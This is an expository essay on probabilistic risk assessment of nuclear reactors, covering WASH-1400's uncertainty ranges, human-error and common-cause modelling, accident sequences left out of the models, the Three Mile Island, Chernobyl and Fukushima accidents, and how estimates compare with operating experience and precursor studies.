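The power industry's research institute disagreed about the size of the problem. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), operating experience showed that the study had understated both its uncertainty and its median core-melt frequency by at most a factor of 4. A factor of 4 would still mean one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years instead of one in 20,000. Some of the experience came from naval reactors, whose relevance the Lewis group questioned. The paper also appeared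 before cameras had shown how much of the fuel at Three Mile Island melted in the 1979 accident.

### How a narrow range lowers a product

For a lognormal distribution with a given median, a narrower range means a lower average:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

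WASH-1400 gave medians, and some readers took them for means. Lewis and colleagues thought this was a problem of clear writing rather than statistics, since anyone who knows the error factor can convert one to the other. But the converted mean is accurate only if the error factor is. Suppose the median core melt probability is 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. With an error factor of 5, the mean is about 8 in 100,000, or one melt in 12,000 reactor-years. With the same median and an error factor of 20, the mean is one melt in 3,800 reactor-years.

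The gap grows when analysts multiply. Take two identical components that must both fail to cause an accident. Each has a median failure probability of 10<sup>−3</sup> with an error factor of 10, and no shared cause links them. There are three ways to calculate the chance that both fail:

- Square the median, which gives 10<sup>−6</sup>.
- Square the mean, which gives about 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.
- Square each possible value of the failure probability and take the mean of the squares, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

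George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan explained in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981) why the last answer is right. The analyst is unsure about one number, the failure probability of this type of component, and that number applies to both components. If it is higher than expected for one, it is higher for the other too.

Suppose an analyst thinks a company's valves are equally likely to be all good, each failing one time in 10,000, or all bad, each failing one time in 100. Both valves in a pair fail one time in 100 million if the valves are good and one time in 10,000 if they are bad, which averages to 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The average failure probability of a single valve is about 0.005, and squaring that gives only 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Squaring the average treats half of all pairs as having one good valve and one bad one, but no such pairs exist. It would be correct if the two valves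 came from different companies whose quality was unrelated.

This problem is different from common-cause failure. In the valve example, nothing in the plant links the two valves, and their failures are independent once their quality is known. The failures are correlated in the calculation only because the analyst is uncertain about that quality. A careful calculation has to allow for both this uncertainty and common-cause failure.

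The size of the correction depends heavily on the error factor. For two components with a median failure probability of one in 1,000, the chances per million that both fail are:

| Error factor | Median squared | Mean squared | Mean of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.1 | 50 |

An analyst who uses an error factor of 3 when 10 is justified underestimates the chance of a double failure by a factor of about 20, even if the median and formula are correct.

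The largest figure in the table is somewhat doubtful. Half of it comes from the possibility that each component's failure probability is above 5%, which has a chance of only about one in 400 under the assumed distribution. Few failure records can show whether that chance is realistic. If engineers had another reason to rule out failure probabilities above 5%, the figure would fall by half. The formula is correct, but when the range is wide, its result depends on the part of the distribution that the analyst knows least about.

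### Comparing the ranges with plant records

A 90% range should contain the true value about nine times in ten. Checking this for WASH-1400 required collecting plant records. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the commission started a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, on the Lewis group's recommendation. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed the event reports that American plants had filed between 1969 and 1979 and used them to estimate how often various safety functions had failed.

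Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft who wrote *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), used estimates from operating experience to test WASH-1400 on seven quantities, such as the failure of emergency feedwater and of high-pressure cooling. According to the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's account in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), all seven estimates fell outside WASH-1400's 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well judged, only about one in ten would be expected to fall outside.

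If the seven results were independent, the chance of all seven values falling outside sound ranges would be one in ten million. They probably weren't independent, because the same team produced all seven ranges using similar methods, and the values compared with them all came from one estimate of plant experience. The NRC later recalled that the precursor report, which supplied that estimate, was controversial because it implied a comparatively high rate of severe core damage. The report's figures were also averages for the whole industry, while Rasmussen's team had modelled two particular plants. The count doesn't distinguish values above a range from values below it, so it is evidence of overconfidence rather than of underestimation. Even so, it is hard to explain why all seven values fell outside their ranges unless many of the ranges were too narrow.

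Cooke's remedy was to test the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts give a range for each answer. On the questions that nobody can check, the analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow but still contained the truth about as often as they should.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined how well weighting experts by their performance on test questions had worked in 49 studies. Compared with averaging the experts' median answers, combining their full distributions with equal weights reduced the prediction error by 29%, and weighting the distributions by performance reduced it by 58%. They also considered whether the apparently better experts had just been lucky. An analyst who concluded in every study that the experts really differed would expect to be wrong in about ten of the 49. Performance on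 test questions therefore seems to carry over to other questions, though an expert who is good at predicting pump failures might still be poor at predicting a type of accident that has never happened.

### Putting a number on human error

People can fail in more ways than pumps can. A technician can disable equipment during maintenance, someone can start an accident by mistake, and an operator can make an accident worse or stop it. Much of the human error data in WASH-1400 came from outside the nuclear industry, and the team used expert opinion where such data were lacking.

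Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories set out the standard method in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). The analyst breaks a job into small actions and looks up a basic error probability for each in the handbook. For example, a technician who follows a long written checklist and ticks off every item skips a given item about three times in 1,000, with an error factor of 3. If the checklist has no place for ticks, the figure is one in 100. The analyst then adjusts for conditions. A heavy workload typically doubles the error probability, and a frightening emergency multiplies it by five or more. Finally, the analyst allows for the chance that somebody will notice the mistake. Swain and Guttmann assumed that a person checking routine work against written instructions would miss an error about one time in ten.

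Errors often come in groups, because a person who misunderstands a job may misunderstand it repeatedly. Swain and Guttmann deal with this by having the analyst choose one of five levels of dependence between an error and the one before it. If *p* is the basic probability of the second error, its probability after a first error is:

- *p* with zero dependence
- (1 + 19*p*)/20 with low dependence
- (1 + 6*p*)/7 with moderate dependence
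- (1 + *p*)/2 with high dependence
- 1 with complete dependence

Suppose a technician has to reopen a valve on each of two cooling trains after maintenance, and forgets each valve three times in 1,000.

| Dependence | Chance of forgetting the second valve after forgetting the first | Chance of forgetting both |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 | 1 in 111,000 |
| Low | 0.053 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 1 in 2,300 |
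| High | 0.50 | 1 in 665 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 333 |

These are the conditional probabilities used in the chain rule. Even low dependence makes the double error about 18 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. It also keeps the chance of the second error, given the first, from falling below one in 20, however careful the technician is. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgment, and that choice affects the result far more than the basic error probability does. During the accident at Three Mile Island, operators discovered that valves that should have been open were closed on both emergency feedwater lines.

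How often crews misunderstand an emergency is harder to estimate than how often they forget a valve. In the handbook's standard curve, the chance that a control-room crew has not diagnosed a problem is one in ten at ten minutes after a clear signal, one in 100 at twenty minutes and one in 1,000 at thirty. The curve's shape is plausible, but real emergencies are too rare to show whether the thirty-minute figure should be one in 1,000 or one in 50.

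Lewis and colleagues were surprised that critics had said so little about human error in WASH-1400 when the results depended so much on it. None of the reviewers specialized in human error, but the specialists they asked mostly thought the study team had done well with poor data. The reviewers thought the study might have missed some sequences in which a human error had serious consequences, and they saw no easy way to weigh this against the credit it had failed to give operators.

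### Several teams, one system

An error factor covers the uncertainty that one team recognises in its own numbers, while benchmark exercises measure how much the answer depends on who does the analysis.

In the late 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy had fifteen teams from eleven countries estimate human error in the same two situations at a German nuclear plant, a routine test and an operating upset. André Poucet of the research centre reported that their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Different methods explained some of this, but teams using the same method also disagreed widely because they had different ideas of what the operators would do and which mistakes to include.

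A later international study compared predictions of this kind with the behaviour of fourteen real crews in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. This was a useful check on whether analysts had understood what made a task hard, but a much weaker check on small failure probabilities. If crews fail at a task one time in 100, there is an 87% chance that all fourteen will succeed, and if they fail one time in 1,000, the chance is 99%.

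The problem extends beyond human error. Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues had seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage site for *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accidents, though the teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were serious. This result fits the Lewis group's advice to trust these methods more for ranking accidents than for estimating how often they happen.

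A customer usually hires only one assessment team. If that team's report gives an error factor of 5 and another competent team would have produced a figure 50 times higher, the stated range leaves out most of the uncertainty, and an average calculated from it will probably be too low. Disagreement between teams doesn't show that the typical estimate is too low, however, since some estimates must be too high if others are too low.

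## Accident sequences missing from the model

Better failure rates and common-cause factors improve an estimate only for the accident sequences that analysts have included in the model. The calculated core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of those sequences, so leaving out a sequence that could happen always lowers it.

With a beta factor of 0.1, the calculated core damage frequency for the earlier plant with three cooling trains was one in 10,000 per year. If the model omitted a river flood that occurs once in 1,000 years, cutting off grid power and disabling all three trains, the real core damage frequency would be about one in 900 per year, 11 times the calculated figure. Collecting more data on pumps would not reveal the omission.

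Leaving out a way to stop an accident raises the estimated risk. WASH-1400, for example, mostly ignored operators' ability to improvise. A model with missing accident sequences can therefore still overstate the total risk if its other errors raise the estimate enough.

### Why nobody can prove a fault tree complete

Reviewers can check a fault tree's gates and arithmetic by reading it, but to check that it is complete they would need a separate list of everything that could go wrong, which the analysts would already have used if it existed. Lewis and colleagues called completeness in the mathematical sense "conceptually impossible" and asked instead that analysts show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to risk. They considered an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

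The standard definition of risk has the same difficulty. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to a report on the Fukushima accident, defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of something that can go wrong, its likelihood, and its consequences. The set has to include all the important triplets, but the definition gives no way to tell whether it does.

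Operating experience provides only a loose check. By 1978, water-cooled reactors had run for 659 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if missing sequences had made the real core-melt rate 90 times WASH-1400's estimate, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no core melts in that time.

The reviewers also considered whether any partial accidents had occurred that WASH-1400 hadn't foreseen, and recognised none except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some concluded that missing sequences would raise the estimate by a small factor at most, not by a factor of ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The first group's argument was weakest for accidents in which several failures share a cause, because these can happen without many partial failures beforehand.

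### How sequences get left out

Some sequences are missing because nobody has thought of them. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) argue in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that risk models are good at finding failures that spread through designed connections but poor at finding those that spread in other ways. For example, the DC-10's baggage door had no designed connection to the controls that its failure destroyed.

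Analysts also deliberately drop sequences that look too rare to matter, because the possible combinations are practically endless. But many rare sequences can add up. A thousand sequences with a frequency of one in 100 million each add up to one in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point with bridge, in which any particular hand has a probability of one in 635 billion, yet every deal gives each player a hand that unlikely. Rasmussen's team said that the sequences it had dropped contributed little in total. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this, but they hadn't checked it.

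Screening leads to larger underestimates when analysts do it before accounting for shared causes. If they treat the three cooling trains as independent, they calculate a frequency of one in ten million per year for the sequence in which all three fail. A rule that drops sequences rarer than one in a million per year removes it, so nobody applies the beta factor that would have raised its frequency to one in 10,000. Lewis and colleagues worried about this in WASH-1400 because its team had considered shared causes only in event trees already selected for other reasons.

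The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed. They thought the best protection was to start with the initiating events, which are mostly known and few enough to list. Their list included fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, floods, tsunamis and hurricanes. If engineers defend a plant well against each of these and can put a limit on the remaining risk, it matters less whether they have traced every sequence that might follow.

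Finally, a study may exclude a whole class of hazards from the start. Many studies cover only internal events, such as pump failures and pipe breaks, and leave out earthquakes and floods from outside the plant. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the American nuclear regulator, objects that plant owners' studies also ignored the used fuel stored in pools and assumed that the reactor vessel couldn't fail. They also assumed that plants had no design defects and always followed the safety rules, although owners reported hundreds of design problems and more than a thousand violations a year. Many of these were probably minor, and equipment failure records already reflect some of them, so the counts don't show how much risk the studies missed.

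Analysts usually state such limits, but readers can miss them when someone quotes only the final number. An internal-events study of a Japanese reactor, Shimane Prefecture's *確率論的安全評価* (2013) ("Probabilistic Safety Assessment"), gives a mean core damage frequency of 1.8 in 100 million per reactor-year. The error factor of about 5 covers only uncertainty in the data. If that uncertainty is lognormal, the 95th percentile is about 5.6 in 100 million. An earthquake or tsunami that damaged the core once in a million years would raise the total to about 57 times the calculated mean, far above that range.

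### An experiment with missing branches

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, published in 1978, on whether people notice when a diagram leaves out something important. Three psychologists showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch.

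Some students saw a tree with three of its six main branches (starting, ignition and mischief) removed. The instructions told them that the branches shown probably didn't cover all possibilities. The 93 students who saw the full tree gave 39% of failures to those three branches together and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students who saw the shortened tree had noticed everything that was missing, they would have given about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%.

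The researchers repeated part of the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| People and branches shown | "Other" if they had noticed everything missing | "Other" as they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students: battery, fuel, engine | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 44.1% | 21.5% |

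The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", whereas students who saw the same tree moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but these figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better. Both groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased and still didn't adjust fully.

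People may fail to adjust for missing causes because those causes don't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested two other possible explanations, that people were unsure which causes belonged under which branch and that they trusted the tree to list the main ones. Trusting a tree's author can be reasonable, though it would make a reviewer less useful. In a second study by Slovic and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely.

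The experiment is better evidence about people who review a risk assessment than about those who write one, since the participants started from a fault tree that someone else had built. Professional analysts also have more time and can consult accident reports and other specialists. Even so, three reactor accidents after WASH-1400 involved things that the risk studies of the time had left out.

### Three Mile Island

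On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure in the reactor, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close. Another instrument made it look as though the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps, which had started automatically. Part of the core melted.

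WASH-1400 had described most of the elements of the Three Mile Island accident. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's priorities didn't reflect the report's findings about routine upsets, small leaks and human error. Lochbaum quotes the commission's Robert Bernero, who said in 1983 that risk analysis "had anticipated a TMI-type event" and blamed the nuclear community for concentrating on numerical safety goals instead of using the analysis to manage risks.

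WASH-1400 included this type of accident, but it lacked a good account of why operators would turn down working pumps. Benjamin and colleagues say that the upset became a core melt mainly because of inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor WASH-1400 left out when it estimated the chance that emergency water would fail to reach the core. Slovic and colleagues also blame poor training for the operators' repeated misdiagnoses.

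The same thing had nearly happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The Lewis group thought partial accidents of this kind would reveal missing sequences, but wrote a year after this one that any such events had so far escaped recognition.

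### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. They had switched off the emergency cooling system, disabled some automatic shutdown signals and withdrawn nearly all the control rods. The reactor surged in power and exploded.

Specialists distinguish errors of omission, in which someone skips a required step, from errors of commission, in which someone performs a step wrongly or does something the system doesn't call for. Benjamin and colleagues classify the Chernobyl errors as errors of commission and say they were beyond the scope of existing risk analyses.

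Errors of commission are hard to model because so many are possible. An analyst can list 20 possible omissions for a procedure with 20 steps, but there is no comparable list of everything else that people might do. Deliberate actions are also not independent, because an operator who disables one safety system to finish a test has the same motive to disable another. Swain and Guttmann's levels of dependence could account for this, but only after an analyst had thought of the actions.

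The Chernobyl accident provides little evidence about the accuracy of WASH-1400's numbers, since the study covered American designs. The Soviet reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and inserting its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. An international review in 1992 attributed more of the accident to these design faults than earlier accounts had. A better model of the operators would therefore have covered only part of the accident.

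Three decades later, *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, by Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, listed the intentional disabling of safety systems among the problems that existing techniques still couldn't routinely handle.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami followed. The plant had protection against a wave of 5.7 metres, according to Epstein's *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2011). Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reported a wave of 14 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical switchgear and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

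TEPCO's earlier risk assessments had put the core damage frequency at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power, and generally about one in ten million during shutdown. Japanese officials and industry representatives told the National Academies that these assessments covered only internal events. If a tsunami large enough to flood the site and melt a core came once in 1,000 years, it would contribute 1,000 times as much to the core damage frequency as TEPCO's full-power estimate.

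The assessments included station blackouts, in which a reactor loses both grid power and its own backup generators. However, the analysts studied one reactor at a time and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply power. Suppose a reactor has such a blackout once in 10,000 years. If its neighbour cannot help one time in 100, the reactor is left without power once in a million years. If half of the blackouts come from an event that also disables the neighbour, the reactor is left without power about once in 20,000 years.

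After the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1, 2 and 3 couldn't get power from neighbouring units, and all three melted down. The assumption that a reactor can get power from its neighbour was correct for Unit 5, which used a surviving diesel generator at Unit 6.

Events at one reactor also disrupted work at others. Siu and colleagues report that trucks carrying generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout. Workers didn't connect one to a system at Unit 2 until the following afternoon, and minutes later a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment. A model of Unit 2 alone would not have included that explosion.

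The tsunami was missing partly because of the method available. In 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating the tsunami height used in nuclear plant design, and TEPCO used it to get the 5.7 metres. An event tree requires the frequency of waves of different heights, which a single design height doesn't provide. The society had drafted a probabilistic method by 2009 but didn't publish the final version until 2011. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan began work on a risk assessment method for tsunamis two months after the accident and finished it that December. That speed suggests technical difficulty wasn't the main obstacle, although the Atomic Energy Society could build on the civil engineers' work.

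The regulator hadn't required a wider assessment either. In 2003 it left risk assessments to the plant operators' discretion. Guidelines for assessing earthquake risk had existed since 2006. The regulator asked operators to review their plants against a new earthquake standard, but they hadn't finished the reviews by 2011.

### Was the tsunami a known risk?

Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk. They acknowledge that some people would call it underappreciated, but argue that a single such accident could have been bad luck with an extremely rare event. There is good evidence that people knew about the hazard. The Lewis group listed tsunamis among the known initiating events in 1978. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers used a 2002 warning from the government's earthquake research body to calculate that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send water 15.7 metres high onto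 the site. The company asked the civil engineers' society to study the matter further and didn't build higher defences in the meantime.

Siu and colleagues say that risk analysts generally discounted external floods before Fukushima, even though floods had affected the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the Madras plant in India in 2004. The paper mentions an urge to dismiss lessons from foreign plants with different designs. People who live with floods can be just as limited by their experience. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in 1962 that managers of flood-plain property seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

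A known hazard, such as a tsunami, can still be missing from a risk estimate. TEPCO's figure of one in a million greatly understated the plant's total risk, whatever its engineers knew. But their knowledge affects the remedy, because acting on the 2008 calculation would have helped more than a more imaginative search for new sequences. The International House of Japan's review of the accident (2026) cites a similar judgment by the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which thought that a habit of challenging assumptions might have helped TEPCO cope with the tsunami and keep the cores cool.

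### What analysts added after 2011

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan revised its standard for earthquake risk and wrote one for tsunamis. Yamaguchi, Nakamura and colleagues (2014) explain in *Revision of the AESJ Standard for Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysts now had to consider correlations between damaged components and how the first shock might weaken a sea wall or building before the wave arrives. The revision also covered aftershocks, used-fuel pools and the routes workers need to bring in emergency equipment.

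Siu and colleagues warn that analysts who consider only waves above the design height will miss smaller floods that combine with other faults. At the Onagawa plant, further up the Japanese coast, the 2011 tsunami stayed below the level of the site but still got past a barrier and caused significant flooding. Inspections of American plants after Fukushima found that failed seals and unexamined routes for water could create significant risk in floods well below the design level.

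A crude flood model can also overstate the risk. Some analysts assume that any flood above a certain height melts the core. This assumption leaves out watertight doors, advance warnings and repairs, so it exaggerates the value of a higher wall relative to these measures.

The calculation has to change for sites with several reactors. If two reactors each suffer core damage once in 10,000 years and their accidents never coincide, the site has an accident about once in 5,000 years, with one damaged core each time. If the same events always damage both, the site has an accident once in 10,000 years, with two damaged cores. The frequency per reactor is the same in both cases, but in the second, emergency crews have to deal with two melting cores at once. Siu and colleagues said in 2016 that analysts still needed suitable measures of risk for accidents involving several reactors, and software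 that could solve the larger models in a reasonable time.

Coverage remained uneven for some years. The National Academies reported in 2014 that every American plant had a risk assessment that included external events, but often in a limited way. Only a few assessments included external floods or the risks during low power and shutdown. Assessments for new plants had to cover internal and external events in all operating modes.

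TEPCO's *原子炉注水系に関する確率論的安全評価* ("Probabilistic Safety Assessment of the Reactor Water Injection System"), produced after the accident, estimates how often the cooling of the three wrecked reactors might fail and damage the fuel in one of them again. Internal events contribute 8.2 in 100,000 per year and large tsunamis contribute 13 in 100,000, or about 60% of the total, so an assessment limited to internal events would have missed more than half of the estimated risk. The tsunami share could be quite different at an operating reactor, which has other equipment and defences. It tends to be larger where the internal systems are very reliable, because improving a pump does not make a tsunami less likely.

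## Reactor estimates compared with operating experience

If analysts overlook floods and underrate shared causes of failure, cores should melt more often than their models predict. In 1975 nobody could check this, because American reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years. The world total is now about 20,000, and three accidents have melted cores at commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi.

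### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, put the world's experience at 15,000 reactor-years, a total that reactors had reached by about 2014. WASH-1400's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, so it implies 0.75 melts in that time. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them when the expected number is λ:

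P(k) = λ<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup> / k!

If the expected number of accidents (λ) is 0.75, the chance of no accidents is 47%, of one 35%, of two 13%, and of three or more about 4%. Either the world's reactors have been unlucky or the estimate was too low for them.

The study's own upper bound, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, fits the record much better. It gives an expected 3.75 accidents, close to the three that occurred. The chance of exactly three is 21% at the upper bound and 3% at the central estimate, so the observed count is about six times as likely at the upper bound.

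More than 400 reactors have been running since then with no further core melts, bringing the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the end of 2026. At WASH-1400's central estimate, the expected number of melts is now one, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The odds in favour of the upper bound have dropped from 6:1 to a little over 2:1. Twelve years without a melt have made WASH-1400 look better, but perhaps only because reactors are safer than the ones Rasmussen's team studied, a possibility this test can't check because it assumes a steady rate.

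### Which accidents and which reactors to count

The answer also depends on what is counted. The table uses Wheatley and colleagues' regional totals, which exclude China.

| Count | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Expected at 1 in 4,000 | Actual number | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 15,000 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 4% |
| Melted cores worldwide | 15,000 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.1% |
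| Accidents outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 12,600 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 2 | 13% |
| Accidents in the United States, Canada and northern and western Europe | 9,800 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 1 | 39% |
| Accidents in the United States | 4,300 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 1 | 19% |

Three cores melted at Fukushima, so the world has had three accidents but five melted cores. WASH-1400's figure is a rate per reactor, so it should be compared with the number of cores. Five melts in 15,000 reactor-years is one in 3,000, and Wheatley and colleagues give a 95% range of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But the Poisson formula assumes that melts are independent, and a single tsunami caused three of the five. The 0.1% in the table is therefore much too small, and the range should be wider. The number of accidents is better for judging whether bad luck could explain the record.

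Chernobyl is the easiest accident to exclude, since Rasmussen's team never claimed to describe Soviet reactors. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were boiling water reactors of American design, like Peach Bottom, although the team hadn't studied any plant on a coast with large tsunamis. Judging WASH-1400 only on what it covered leaves American plants and one accident, which is weak evidence. Every row still has more accidents than the central estimate predicts, but the last row has only one, so the only lower count possible was zero.

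Adding early reactors would make the record look much worse. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) lists seven accidents at experimental and demonstration reactors between 1952 and 1969, but excludes them from the record because the reactors were small. It also excludes the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain, a weapons facility that operated under very different conditions, and accidents that melted less than 1% of a core. At Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, for example, about 50 kilograms of fuel melted out of more than 100 tonnes.

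These exclusions are fair in a test of WASH-1400, which was about large commercial plants. Counting the seven early accidents would give ten accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,500 reactor-years. Someone estimating the risk of a completely new type of reactor might reasonably include those early accidents.

### Turning a near miss into a probability

Three accidents are too few to settle much, so the NRC's precursor programme tries to estimate an accident rate from near misses, which are far more common. Minarick and Kukielka, of the contractor Science Applications, went through about 19,400 event reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979. They picked 529 for detailed review and classed 169 of those as precursors. A precursor had to involve the failure of a safety function, the weakening of more than one, or an unusual initiating event such as a complete loss of grid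 power.

For each precursor, the analysts drew an event tree that started from what had happened. They counted equipment that had failed as failed, and assigned equipment that had worked its usual probability of failing. The result is called the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core.

Suppose grid power fails at the plant with three cooling trains, and train A doesn't start but train B does. Core damage would have required both B and C to fail. The chance of that is one in 10,000 if the trains are independent, but one in 20 in the damp building, where one failure makes the next more likely. Although the near miss really happened, the estimate of how close it came to core damage is only as good as the analyst's model of how failures depend on each other.

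Many precursors are faults found before anything else goes wrong. Suppose all three trains were out of order for two weeks without anyone noticing. The grid fails once in ten years, so the chance of it failing in those two weeks was 0.1 × 2/52, or about one in 260. The estimate depends heavily on how long the fault could have been present. When a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down properly in June 1980, the analysts put the chance of severe core damage at only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the shutdown system had worked not long before.

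Minarick and Kukielka also allowed for repairs. They counted a failure as a tenth of a failure if operators could easily have fixed it from the control room, and as half if someone would have had to go to the equipment. They chose these weights by judgment rather than measurement.

Dividing the total by 432 reactor-years gave 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's rate for core melts. Severe core damage isn't quite the same as a melt, and Duke Power, a power company, thought the two measures differed by about a factor of ten. Adjusting for that would still leave a rate about 3 to 9 times WASH-1400's.

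Three events account for about 84% of the higher estimate. Three Mile Island added 1 to the total because the core was actually damaged, and the Browns Ferry fire added 0.39. The third event, a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, added 0.25. A dropped light bulb there caused an electrical fault that disabled many of the instruments.

Counting Three Mile Island as a certainty biases the total upwards. Suppose ten events each had a one in ten chance of melting a core, and one of them did. Adding the ten chances gives 1, the number of melts that occurred, but scoring the melt as 1 and the other nine events as 0.1 each gives 1.9. A consistent analyst would score Three Mile Island by the probability that an accident that began as it did would end in a melt.

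The programme put the chance of severe core damage at about one in 800 for the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, which was similar to the one at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was at low power, which made its incident much less dangerous, but it is not obvious that an analyst looking at Three Mile Island without knowing the outcome would have put the probability anywhere near 1.

There were also errors in the other direction, because the screening missed some precursors. In the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report* (1982), the transcript of a briefing for the commissioners, Minarick described rechecking a 10% sample of the reports and estimated that the screening had caught about 83% of the precursors.

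### The industry's critique

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American industry's safety institute, reviewed the study in September 1982 and concluded that it overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of 30. Robert Minogue, the NRC's research director, replied in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (1983) that the factor of 30 apparently came from leaving Three Mile Island out of the comparison. When his staff applied the same calculation to both sets of numbers, the results differed by a factor of between four and seven.

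| | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Browns Ferry fire would damage the core | 39% | 0.36% |
| Chance that the Rancho Seco incident would damage the core | 25% | 0.036% |
| Severe core damage, all events | 1 in 220 reactor-years | 1 in 1,300 reactor-years |

These analysts studied reports of the same fire years afterwards, yet their estimates differed by a factor of about 100. INPO's figure is close to the one in 300 that Rasmussen's team had given. Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust the operators to improvise, and INPO thought the precursor study gave them too little credit.

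Some of the industry's complaints were clearly right. The owner of the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin pointed out that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Correcting the mistake cut the probability for one event there from 1.8% to about 0.012%, a factor of 150. Many of the event trees were generic, so the analysts may well have made similar mistakes about other plants. The NRC's own licensing staff also thought the study had counted some risks several times.

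INPO's treatment of Three Mile Island was less convincing. INPO spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience in several countries, which made it count as 0.27 of an accident, but didn't search the extra 1,000 or so reactor-years for more precursors. It also gave plants credit for equipment and procedures they acquired after 1979. Such credit makes sense in a forecast, but as Minogue objected, Minarick and Kukielka were describing the past.

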